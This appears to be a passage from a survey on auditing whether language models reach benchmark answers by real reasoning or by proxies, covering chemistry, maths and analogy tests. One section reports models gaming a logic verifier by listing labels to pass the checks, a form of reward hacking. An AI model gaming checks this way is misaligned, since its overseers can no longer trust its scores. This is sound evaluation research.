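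Xie and colleagues also report that Reliance Margin and Counterfactual Flip Rate rank the measurements differently. Sol's margin was higher for hydrogen NMR listed atom by atom (25 points) than for carbon NMR peaks (13 points), but its flip rate was lower (54% against 67%). The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference in margin runs from −1.5 to 27 points and the interval for the difference in flip rate barely excludes zero. Much of the difference in margin also comes from the shuffled version. Sol scored 58% with the original hydrogen data and 54% with the original carbon data, so it must have scored about 33% and 42% with the shuffled data. It scored 43% with no measurement. If a misleading measurement lowers a model's score below its score with no measurement, the margin rises even though the model uses the correct measurement no better. An auditor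 should therefore also report the gain over the version with the measurement removed, which was 15 points for the hydrogen data and 12 for the carbon data.

Scores for different kinds of measurement are not directly comparable, because the benchmark's NMR data covered only atoms in the visible part of the molecule, while the other measurements covered the whole molecule, including the missing piece. This may explain why most models did better with ultraviolet–visible spectra than with NMR, although chemists usually learn more about structure from NMR. Adding measurements did not always help. Gemma's accuracy fell from 74% with infrared and Raman spectra to 54% with all the measurements, while Astra reached 98.5% on the original versions with all of them.

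Many of the candidates differ in whether they have a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen), which absorbs strongly in a well-known part of the infrared spectrum. A model can therefore follow the evidence by checking for that one band, which is sound chemistry but simpler than interpreting a whole spectrum.

The same group, the carbonyl, also led the models to wrong answers about dipole moments. A carbonyl is polar, so adding one usually makes a molecule's dipole larger, but the contributions of different bonds can also cancel out. In one item, the molecule with the extra carbonyl had a dipole of 1.46 debye, and the one without it had 5.38. Given the value 1.46, all four OpenAI and Anthropic models wrongly chose the molecule without the carbonyl. Xie and colleagues found 35 items with a pair of candidates that differed only by a carbonyl. The molecule with the carbonyl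 had the larger dipole in 25 of these items and the smaller dipole in 10. Astra got 5 of the 25 wrong and 7 of the 10. Luna, Sol and Opus each got 7 or 8 wrong in both sets.

These are agreement and conflict items for the proxy "more carbonyls, larger dipole", and the gap between them is large for every model. But there are only ten conflict items, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the errors. Adding a carbonyl also changes the molecule's shape, so the conflict items might be harder for other reasons. Astra's explanation in the printed example does support the proxy reading, since it argued that the extra carbonyl fitted poorly with such a low value.

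### Writing the same molecule differently

SMILES makes invariance tests easy to build, because one molecule can be written as many valid strings and standard software can generate them. *Lost in Translation* (Ganeeva, Sakhovskiy and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such test, called AMORE, which compares a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent strings inside the model. For each molecule, AMORE searches all the rewritten strings for the one whose embedding is nearest to that of the original string. The model passes if that string represents the same molecule.

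Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*, extended the test to more models and more ways of rewriting. All were small by current standards, with at most 770 million parameters. Text+Chem T5, one of the better ones, got the following results on about 3,300 molecules:

| Change to the SMILES string | Nearest match is the same molecule |
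|---|---|
| New numbers for the rings | 97% |
| Ring bonds written as alternating single and double bonds | 77% |
| Conversion to a standard spelling | 63% |
| Random order of atoms | 47% |
| Every hydrogen atom written out | 5% |

Ganeeva and colleagues conclude that such models overfit to one format instead of learning about molecules. The 5% figure is weak evidence for that, because the training data contained hardly any strings with the hydrogens written out. Chemists almost never write them out, and doing so roughly doubles the average length of a string. Different embeddings are not necessarily a fault either, since a model could store the spelling alongside the structure and still answer correctly.

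The answers changed, which is what matters for an audit. When the strings included every hydrogen, the typical error in predicting solubility rose from 0.87 to 7.93 on a logarithmic scale. New ring numbers raised it only to between 0.93 and 0.99. The changes that did the most damage in this test also did the most in the embedding test.

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models could count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 89% right when the molecule was written in standard SMILES. When the atoms were listed in random order, accuracy fell by about 40% at every reasoning setting.

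The researchers identify a likely proxy for the distance between two marked atoms. Their standard strings always begin with one of these atoms, so the position of the other often reveals the distance. If X is a marked atom, the string XCCCX has three carbons between the marks, and the path is four bonds long. The string C(X)CCX represents the same molecule, so the path is still four bonds long, but only two carbons are between the marks. A model that counted the atoms between the marks and added one would answer four for the first string and three for the second.

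Rewriting the strings did less harm on other tasks. When asked for a molecule's systematic name, o3-mini did about as well with randomly ordered strings as with standard ones. A general inability to read unusual SMILES therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop on shortest paths. The result is also consistent with the model using the positional proxy, which doesn't help in naming a molecule. But tracing a path through a scrambled string takes more steps, which may explain part of the drop.

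Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, tested 38 models with downloadable weights on tasks such as counting a molecule's rings or listing the atoms in them. The ten best models all lost accuracy when the researchers randomised the order of the atoms, wrote ring bonds as alternating single and double bonds, or renumbered the rings. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns in the text. Renumbering the rings gives the cleanest evidence because it removes no information and adds no step. Standard SMILES notation marks the atoms of aromatic rings with lower-case letters, but once the bonds are written as alternating, the model has to work out for itself which rings are aromatic. Bartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the item harder.

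Switching to a different notation is an even rougher test. *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gave four models from 2024 the same molecules in five notations. The models generally predicted better from systematic names and InChI, another standard notation, than from SMILES, and they did badly with SELFIES. When GPT-4o predicted how strongly molecules interact with water, its typical error was 3.82 with SMILES and 12.24 with SELFIES. With five solved examples in the prompt, the errors were 1.58 and 1.57.

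The gap vanished, which suggests that GPT-4o's trouble with SELFIES was at least partly unfamiliarity. But the examples were the molecules most similar to the one in question, together with their measured values. A model could do well by giving an answer close to those values without reading the new string properly, so similarity to the examples may have replaced the lost information. Random examples in the same notation would show how much of the recovery came from getting used to the format. (Disguising a molecule so that the model can't recognise it is a different test, for which the notation has to hide the identity.)

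Even a tiny edit to a molecule can change its real properties, as activity cliffs show, so editing the molecule is not an invariance test. In *Do LLMs Truly Generalize in the Molecular Domain?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small structural edits to molecules from the training data and found that one edit could substantially lower performance on common tasks. An auditor using such edits needs the right answer for every edited molecule, and should count a changed prediction as an error only where the true value did not change with it.

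### Rewording and renumbering mathematics problems

Mathematics problems are easy to vary because a program can recalculate the answer. The best-known test, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Changing the names is an invariance test, while changing the numbers is a counterfactual test of the answer and also an invariance test of the method, since the same steps still lead to the solution.

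Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point, while the worst-affected small model lost about nine. Contamination could explain such losses, because GSM8K had been public since 2021 and a model that had memorised an answer would get the renumbered version wrong. Harder arithmetic could also explain them, because multiplying 37 by 48 is more error-prone than multiplying 3 by 4, even though the method is the same. An auditor should therefore draw the new numbers from the same range as the old ones.

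The largest losses came from adding a sentence that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell by about 32 points for GPT-4o and about 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The models may have been trying to use every number given, which works in most textbook problems. A reader could also take some of the added sentences as hints that the items they mention should not count.

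Later tests changed which method would solve the problem. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues edited 279 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics in two ways. Simple edits left the original solution method intact, while hard edits changed just as little text but made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard edits. Some models applied the old method without noticing that it no longer worked, which is the error a conflict item should reveal. But the new problems often needed a more difficult method, so the size of the loss doesn't measure how often models made this error. To measure that, an auditor has to count the wrong answers that match what the old method would give.

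Current models are far stronger at mathematics than those in these studies, so the published accuracy losses are not reliable estimates for them. Grade-school templates are a poor test for a model that makes almost no mistakes on them. If a model scores 99% on both the original and the altered problems, it may be using a sound method or it may have seen thousands of variants, and the scores can't distinguish the two. The auditor should build variants from problems that the model solves often but not always.

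### Renaming the objects in a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran an invariance test without giving the model a second item. Their puzzles describe some trains and their cars, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule in a logic language, so that a program can check it, and the rule has to explain the labels. An example in plain English is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

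The simplest checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. A model can pass without finding a rule by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Some answers contained the same list in a form that looked like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has any of several specific cars, one taken from each eastbound train.

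Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT) checks each answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy that renames every train and car. Colours, lengths and all other facts stay the same. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but an answer that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

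On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took this shortcut 4 times and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model of that family, took it 368 times. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% and took the shortcut in 184, so the simple checker would have credited it with solving about 77%. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

The researchers link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards those that pass. None of the models they classed as trained without it took the shortcut, though they only presumed this classification for OpenAI's models. Two of the three OLMo models known to have had such training also took no shortcuts, so the training seems to make the behaviour possible without guaranteeing it.

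Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a direct experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles, changing only the checker used for rewards. One copy was trained with the simple checker and the other with the checker that renames the trains. For the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about halfway through the 500 training steps. Then the simple checker's score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. Training with an automatic checker that accepts lists can therefore lead a model to write them. This was one pair of runs with one fairly small model, so it is unclear how readily this happens elsewhere.

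Listing the labels is closer to reward hacking than to the other proxy strategies, and a better checker fixes it. IPT catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train individually, as the one with a short red car and a long blue one, or the one with three green cars. Such an answer would pass the renaming test without explaining anything, but testing it on new trains would expose it.

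### When the altered item is harder

IPT has an advantage over the other tests in this section because the model is never given the altered puzzle. In the other tests, the model has to answer a new item, and it may fail because that item is harder.

Two papers reached different conclusions about how well language models solve letter-string analogies. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) reported that GPT-3 solved such problems at least as well as university students. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then changed the alphabet by moving some letters or replacing the letters with symbols, and printed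 the new order in the prompt. People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people bring to these problems.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the new alphabets had added a second task. To find the next letter, a model has to locate the current one in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at keeping track of positions. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people.

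Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a changed alphabet, so a complete failure to read the list is unlikely. But small errors accumulate when a problem takes several look-ups. If it takes three and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all three right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. These errors alone could explain a drop to 73%, but not a drop to 30%.

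The result with code is strong evidence that GPT-4 could often find the relation between the strings, because a program that counts positions only helps a model that knows what to count. It supports the original claim only in part, since people solved the same problems without such help. Unaided, GPT-4 was much less reliable with a new alphabet than with the familiar one, so a user who relied on its score with the familiar alphabet would have overestimated how well it handled a new one. The models are now old, but whenever accuracy falls on altered items, a model may lack the reasoning being tested, or it may have that reasoning and fail at another step, such as counting.

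Several controls help show whether a model that fails the changed items lacks the main ability or only the ability to do the added step. As with conflict items, people's scores are a useful first check. The auditor can also test the added step by itself, using lists as long as those in the real items, and estimate how large a drop in accuracy it should cause. Doing the added step for the model is more informative still. The auditor could print each letter's position beside it in a letter string, or list the atoms and bonds of an unusual SMILES string. If accuracy recovers, the model had the main ability and lacked the added one.

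The most direct control keeps the difficulty the same and varies only whether the ordinary alphabet still gives the right answer. Suppose the new alphabet swaps *e* and *m* and leaves every other letter in place. If *p q r s* becomes *p q r t*, then *t u v w* becomes *t u v x* in either alphabet, so it is an agreement item. By the same rule, *i j k l* becomes *i j k e* in the new alphabet but *i j k m* in the ordinary one, so it is a conflict item. Both items use the same unfamiliar alphabet and take the same number of steps, so if a model does much worse on conflict items, the difficulty of using a new alphabet can't be the reason.

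Wrong answers on the conflict item also help identify how the model went wrong. A model that follows the ordinary alphabet will answer *i j k m*, and one that copies the last letter of the example will answer *i j k t*. If the wrong answers are scattered over other letters, the model has probably lost its place in the list.

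## Hiding the molecule's identity to separate recall from structural reasoning

A model that recognises a molecule can answer questions about it without reasoning from its structure. Asked for the boiling point of ethanol, it may repeat the 78 °C given in many textbooks. It may also recall a related fact, such as that ethanol mixes freely with water, and estimate from that. For well-known molecules, recall and structural reasoning usually lead to the same answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model used. Many benchmarks take their answers from the literature, which a model may have seen in training. Bartmann and colleagues built MolecularIQ to avoid this, using only questions that a program can answer from the molecule's structure.

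Leaving out a molecule's name does not rule out recall, since some models in the smell benchmark evidently recognised compounds from their SMILES strings. *Blinding* goes further and withholds names, labels or familiar notation so that the model can't answer by recognising the item. But it risks removing information a chemist would need. Researchers have tried hiding the values, the notation and the molecule itself, and the choice of what to hide affects what a drop in the score means.

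### Transforming the values

Remembering a molecule's property value helps a model little if the test changes the scale. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (Joe, Song and Chang, 2026) used this approach to test seven language models on 56 tasks with transformed values. The models had to predict molecular properties from examples in the prompt. They predicted ordinary molecular weights almost perfectly but did worse after nonlinear transformations, which do more than change a scale's units or zero point. Conventional machine-learning models held up better and overtook the language models.

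Joe and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to shortcuts. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the suspected shortcut as counting tokens, the short pieces of text a language model splits its input into.

Molecular weight is a doubtful example of a shortcut, though, because it is a sum over atoms. Ethanol, CCO, has two carbon atoms, one oxygen and six hydrogens, so its weight is

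2 × 12.011 + 15.999 + 6 × 1.008 = 46.07

A model that counts a molecule's atoms and adds their weights is using the definition of molecular weight, not a proxy for it. Language models also seem able to recall the atomic weights this requires. When Busch and colleagues asked nine models for the atomic weights of 41 elements, 96% of the answers were right to three significant digits.

Estimating molecular weight by counting tokens or characters would be a real shortcut. It works fairly well on ordinary organic molecules because carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms have similar weights, so a longer string usually means a heavier molecule. It fails on CBr (bromomethane), which has as many characters as CCO (ethanol) but weighs 94.94, because a bromine atom is more than six times as heavy as a carbon atom. It also fails on C-C-O, a longer but valid way to write ethanol. An auditor could use items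 like these to test whether a model adds up atoms or goes by length.

The drop in performance under transformation doesn't establish whether the model was recalling values or reasoning from structure. Suppose the examples show the square of the molecular weight, so that ethanol's value is 2,122. A model that correctly adds up the atomic weights gets 46.07, but it must still infer from the examples that it should square the result. It could fail to do so even though its original method was sound. Conventional models learn both versions of the task from examples, so they have no existing calculation for the transformation to disrupt.

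Whether the models took a shortcut therefore depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. Joe and colleagues wanted to test learning from examples, and the untransformed task was a bad test of this because a model that can calculate a molecular weight unaided gets full marks without learning anything from the examples. In a test of reasoning about structure, the same calculation would be a correct method.

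The number of examples matters too. Busch and colleagues supplied 1,000, far more than Joe and colleagues, and found that GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could still predict solubility values after a nonlinear transformation. The transformation was a sine wave with two full cycles, so compounds with very different solubilities could share a value, and knowing the true solubility barely helped. The models' predictions correlated with the transformed values at 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.68 to 0.96 after a simple rescaling. Averaging the values of structurally similar molecules gave a correlation of only 0.49.

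### Checking for exact recall

The sine wave was a side check in a larger study in which Busch and colleagues removed information from the prompt in stages. They tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on three datasets that all predate 2018. The first gives the solubility of 1,128 compounds in water. The second gives the lipophilicity of 4,200 compounds, meaning how much more readily each dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. The third, QM7, gives the calculated energy needed to break each of 6,834 small molecules into separate atoms.

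Before hiding anything, the researchers checked whether the models had memorised these values. They asked for each value without giving examples and compared the digits. A model that only estimates will often get the first digit right, but its second digit should then match by chance only about 10% of the time. A model that recalls the value should get both right. The positive control was atomic weights and boiling points listed on Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly memorised, and the negative control was measurements of antiviral potency published after the models' training data ended.

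| Data | First three digits right | Second digit right, if the first is | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.3% | 11% | 0.78 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.3% | 12% | 0.39 |
| QM7 energies | 0.2% | 18% | 0.01 |
| Antiviral potency (unseen) | 0.1% | 9% | 0.37 |
| Atomic weights (known) | 96% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Boiling points (known) | 42% | 82% | 0.88 |

The three older collections resemble the unseen data rather than the memorised numbers. The 18% for QM7 is a little high because some second digits are more common than others in that collection; the third digit matched only 8% of the time. Busch and colleagues conclude that the models were probably not retrieving these values verbatim. The solubility results show that a model can predict well without exact recall. However, comparing digits can't detect approximate recall, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed.

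The same group found much more recall in September 2026. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models on 12 collections of molecular data. On five of the collections, more than half the models retrieved published values exactly, while on the others only isolated cases occurred. With the same molecules and prompt, the test flagged recall 89% more often at the higher of two reasoning settings. The earlier study had asked for only the number, without reasoning, so it may have missed some recall. Finding no recall in one audit therefore doesn't rule it out for another model, another dataset or a higher reasoning setting.

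Recall also distorts comparisons between models. Suppressing it brought the models' prediction errors closer together in relative terms, so part of the difference between models on these benchmarks had come from how much each one recalled.

### Hiding names, values and notation

In the first study, Busch and colleagues used six levels of blinding. They replaced the property's name with "molecular property" or "sample property", reversed the values, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. At the last two levels, they disguised the SMILES strings by consistently replacing each symbol with another character. If C became Q and O became 7, for example, ethanol (CCO) would become QQ7. Rings and branches keep their pattern, so a model can still learn from the examples which symbols go with high values.

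The table shows how often the models got the second digit of a known boiling point right when they got the first digit right, averaged over the nine models, with 30 examples given to each. The last three columns give Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlations on the main datasets with 1,000 examples.

| Property name | Values | SMILES | Boiling-point recall | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
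| Specific | Original | Original | 87% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Specific | Rescaled | Original | 52% | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| "Molecular property" | Original | Original | 83% | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| "Molecular property" | Rescaled | Original | 27% | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| "Sample property" | Original | Disguised | 18% | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| "Sample property" | Rescaled | Disguised | 13% | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

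Hiding the property's name hardly reduced recall, presumably because the models could tell from the other values that the numbers were boiling points. Rescaling the values worked only on weaker models. With the property named and the values rescaled, recall fell to 0% for GPT-5 mini but stayed at 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which evidently recalled the boiling point and converted it to the new scale. Recall fell to about chance only when the researchers also disguised the SMILES strings. Even this may not be enough for newer models, since the September study found that the strongest models sometimes recognised the data from disguised SMILES strings if the original values were still there.

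Busch and colleagues suggest that performance that stays high after blinding, as on solubility, is a sign of robust reasoning, and that a collapse, as on lipophilicity, is a sign of contamination or shallow heuristics. Their own baselines are evidence against this interpretation. They trained a simple linear model only on how often each character occurs in the SMILES string. With 1,000 examples, it reached correlations of 0.89 on solubility, 0.90 on the QM7 energies and 0.40 on lipophilicity, and no fully blinded language model clearly beat it on any of them. Gemini may therefore have reached its correlation of 0.93 on disguised solubility data by doing little more than counting symbols.

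Lipophilicity is the only one of the three properties that counting predicts badly. With full information, Gemini reached 0.72, well above the 0.49 that Busch and colleagues obtained by averaging the values of similar molecules. The digit test had found no exact recall on this collection either. Gemini was probably using chemical knowledge, such as that an acid group makes a molecule more attracted to water, and couldn't apply it once blinding hid which symbols stood for an acid group. If so, blinding removed the structural reasoning it was meant to reveal.

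Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* that Busch and colleagues later conceded much of this point. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch and colleagues acknowledge that substituting characters makes the task harder, so blocked recall can't explain the whole decline. The levels may also differ in whether the prompt names the molecules. The first study describes SMILES strings as the only input, but its sample prompt for the first level also lists names such as benzene and toluene. If the actual runs did the same, the disguised versions also removed the names, which usually help.

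New molecules in ordinary notation avoid most of these difficulties. A model can't have memorised the antiviral measurements, but it can still read the strings. The correlation of 0.37 on these molecules is therefore better evidence of generalisation than any score on disguised strings, although new drug candidates often resemble older ones.

### When examples and prior knowledge conflict

The study's other main claim is that prior knowledge can interfere with learning from examples. The models did worse with 60 examples than with none in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and better with 1,000 than with 60 in 21 of the 27. Busch and colleagues infer that a few examples are enough to disrupt a model's prior knowledge but too few to replace it.

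The comparison is flawed because the prompts differed in more than the number of examples. The prompt without examples named the dataset and asked for a number, while the prompt with examples told the model to find similar molecules, rank them by similarity and calculate a weighted average of their values. A model that followed those instructions would set aside its own knowledge even if nothing conflicted with that knowledge. With only 60 random molecules available, the closest match may not be very similar, so the average will often be a poor prediction.

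The most striking individual result has a similar weakness. When Busch and colleagues hid everything, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on the QM7 energies rose from 0.06 to 0.44, and they suggest that blinding stopped the model from using misleading knowledge. But hiding the property's name and rescaling the values, with the SMILES strings intact, already produced 0.37 of the 0.38 gain. Rescaling alone might explain the whole gain, because the original energies are large negative numbers, roughly between −500 and −2,500, which the researchers suspect models handle badly. An auditor could test this by rescaling the values while keeping the property's name and the original SMILES strings.

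### Describing the target as an edit to another molecule

Su and colleagues tried to hide the molecule's identity without damaging the chemistry. Their Identity-Blinded Reasoning Diagnostic gives the model a similar source molecule and a description in words of how to change it into the target, but never the target's name or SMILES string. For instance, an auditor could describe ethanol as ethylamine, CCN, with the nitrogen group replaced by a hydroxyl group. The model then has to predict a property of the edited molecule.

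There are four conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| C0 | The target's structure, as in an ordinary benchmark |
| C1 | The source's structure and the edit |
| C2 | The same as C1, plus the source's true label |
| C3 | The same as C1, plus a false label for the source |

A label here is the known answer for the source, such as whether it is active against an enzyme. Su and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on six tasks. Two are about smell, one after a structural change (179 items) and the other after replacing a molecule with its mirror image (56). Two are about whether a molecule is active, one against BACE, an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease (136), and the other against HIV (242). In the last two, the model has to give the starting materials needed to make a molecule (42) or the yield of a reaction after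 one ingredient is swapped (100).

To check that the description contains enough information, the researchers first asked the models to write out the SMILES string of each target molecule, which is possible in every task except yield. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%, and all four models rebuilt every mirror image correctly. The description has an advantage over disguised SMILES strings because the model can still use the notation and chemical terms it knows.

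The same check shows a weakness in the blinding, because a model that can rebuild a molecule may then recognise it and recall its property. The diagnostic makes recall less direct, but a good score in C1 would not prove that a model reasoned from structure. Su and colleagues claim only to have reduced the cues to a molecule's identity, and their main results are about failures.

### What happened when the source's label was available

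To interpret the failures, Su and colleagues divided the items by whether the source and target have the same or similar labels. Those that do are agreement items for the proxy "the edit changes nothing", and the rest are conflict items. In C1, where the model doesn't have the source's label, agreement items had a significant advantage in 10 of the 24 combinations of model and task, and conflict items had a significant advantage in 2. In C2, where the model has the label, agreement items had a significant advantage in 22 of the 24.

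The BACE results show the change clearly. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on agreement items and then on conflict items:

| Model | C0: target shown | C1: no label | C2: true label | C3: switched to the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.4% | 72.1% / 42.6% | 100% / 0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 60.3% / 39.7% | 86.8% / 23.5% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 57.4% / 42.6% | 76.5% / 30.9% | 43.4% |
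| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 51.5% | 47.1% / 52.9% | 70.6% / 48.5% | 36.0% |

Claude also scored 100% and 0% on the HIV task in C2. It therefore answered with the source's label on all 378 items across the two activity tasks, regardless of the edit.

For smell, the models had to list descriptors, and Su and colleagues scored each list by

F1 = 2 × (descriptors in both lists) / (length of the model's list + length of the correct list)

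If a model answers "fruity, sweet, green" and the correct list is "fruity, floral", the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. On mirror images in C2, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.994 on agreement items and 0.061 on conflict items. It must have copied the source's descriptors nearly every time, because it averaged only 0.234 when given the target itself and so could hardly have reached 0.994 by predicting smells.

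The starting-material task had a similar gap but a different cause. GPT-5.5 was right on 86% of agreement items and none of the 14 conflict items. In this task, agreement means that the source and target have similar but not identical starting materials. Copying the source's answer would normally be wrong, so the model had to carry the edit over from the product to its starting materials. That takes some understanding of the structure, even if the model wrongly applied the same reaction to targets that needed another one.

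In C3, Su and colleagues changed only the source's label, keeping the source, the edit and the target the same. For yield, 61% to 98% of predictions moved in the same direction as the false label. For the smells of mirror-image molecules, the researchers measured the shift from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a complete switch to the false descriptors). Three models averaged 0.78 or more, and DeepSeek averaged 0.31. After structural changes, the shift was only 0.06 to 0.14, so the models didn't copy labels indiscriminately.

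### When copying is a sensible prediction

Language models were copying labels from prompts well before this study. In *What a Scientific Language Model Knows and Doesn't Know about Chemistry*, Zhao, Edwards and Ji (2023) gave Galactica, a small model trained on scientific text, five molecules with their values and asked for the value of a sixth. About 60% of its answers exactly repeated one of the five values, and 41% repeated the last one. Zhao and colleagues could detect this because two molecules rarely have exactly the same value for a property such as density. With yes-or-no labels, a repeated label could also be a correct prediction, so an auditor has to swap the labels to detect copying, as Su and colleagues did.

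Copied answers had a larger average error than the others for only four of the eight properties. This may be because Galactica was slightly more likely to copy from molecules with similar SMILES strings, and similar molecules often have similar properties.

The same applies to the activity tasks, where the source and target are very similar (a Tanimoto coefficient of at least 0.80). Su and colleagues kept every suitable pair with different labels and drew an equal number with matching labels, so copying the source's label scores exactly 50%. Similar molecules in general probably have matching labels more often than different ones, and the prompts, as they describe them, included no information about the balance.

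Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to such a pair matching, so the odds favour copying by 4 to 1. Suppose it also predicts whether a molecule is active with 57% accuracy, as Claude did on BACE when shown the target. When its prediction contradicts the source's label, the odds in favour of copying fall by a factor of 57/43, or about 1.3, to about 3 to 1. The best policy is still to copy every time, which gives 100% on agreement items and 0% on conflict items. Claude's result is therefore compatible with some knowledge of structure that was too weak to outweigh the label.

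The yield task shows that a source reaction's label can be valuable. When the models saw the target conditions without a source reaction, their average errors ranged from 32 to 56 percentage points. Always guessing the average yield would have given an error of 22. Relying on the source's true yield reduced the errors of three models to between 18 and 21.

Su and colleagues also found that deferring to outside information could help. In a separate experiment, they gave language models scores from a specialised model that matches molecules to smell receptors. Without the scores, four language models chose the right receptor from five options between 14% and 44% of the time. With them, all four were right exactly 55.9% of the time, presumably because they adopted the specialised model's first choice. Gemini, which seems to have relied less on the scores, reached 45.5%.

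### Weak baselines and false labels

An auditor should check whether a model can predict a property before concluding that the model ignores how an edit affects it. On BACE, three of the four models scored 51.5% even when they saw the target's structure, so they showed almost no ability that the blinded conditions could remove.

The HIV task was even less informative. Because Claude has safety restrictions on that subject, the prompts asked about "enzyme inhibitory activity" without mentioning HIV, though the correct answers still came from the HIV data. A model that doesn't know which enzyme is meant, or that the data concern a virus, can't apply much specific chemistry, so the source's label is nearly the only useful information in the prompt.

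A fixed preference for one answer may explain some of the HIV results. Without the source's label, Claude got 93% of agreement items and 52% of conflict items right, while GPT-5.5 got 20% and 52%. Active molecules are rare in the HIV data, so most agreement items probably pair two inactive molecules. A model that nearly always answered "inactive" would get most of these right, and one that nearly always answered "active" would get most of them wrong. Either model would get about half of the conflict items right. Claude's advantage here, one of the ten that Su and colleagues count in C1, may have nothing to do with the source molecule. Checking how often each model answered "active" would settle this.

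Su and colleagues also don't report the C0 scores separately for agreement and conflict items. On the structural smell task, all four models did better on agreement items in C1, but those molecules might have more common and predictable smells. If the same gap appeared in C0, where the models saw the target directly, the source could not be the cause.

The false labels in C3 can reasonably change a model's prediction, so C3 is not an invariance test. The prompt presents each label as the source's measured property, without warning that it is wrong. The label doesn't affect the target's true property, but it does affect the best estimate of that property. A chemist who learned that a very similar molecule was inactive would also revise a prediction. A label from an unrelated molecule would make a fairer invariance test, because it should have little or no effect.

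C3 does show that the labels caused many of the answers. Claude changed its answer to match the new label on 91% of BACE items and 95% of HIV items. The items were otherwise identical, so the greater difficulty of conflict items can't explain these changes. The labels also influenced some answers that models could otherwise get right. On mirror-image conflict items, three of the four models scored lower with the true source label than without it, with Gemini falling from 0.170 to 0.074, because copying replaced some correct descriptors.

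If a benchmark supplies labelled examples in the prompt, and 80% of its test molecules have the same label as a very similar example, a model that copied labels as consistently as Claude did would score 80% without judging the effect of any edit. The auditor should therefore report the score from copying as a proxy-only baseline. Telling the model that half of the pairs have different labels would also help to separate sensible copying from an inability to use the edit. The source's label would then be uninformative by itself, so a model that could judge the effect of an edit would have a reason to do so.

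## Checking how a correct answer was reached

A model can reach the same answer by copying a label or by making a careful prediction. The tests described so far address this problem by changing the items or the prompt. An auditor can also ask the model for the rule it followed, or for its full solution, and judge whether that method uses the target ability.

The auditor scores the method separately from the answer. Before reading any solutions, the auditor lists which kinds of method count as using the target ability. One grader then compares the final answer with the answer key. Another reads the solution without knowing whether the answer was right, since knowing that it was right may make weak reasoning look sound.

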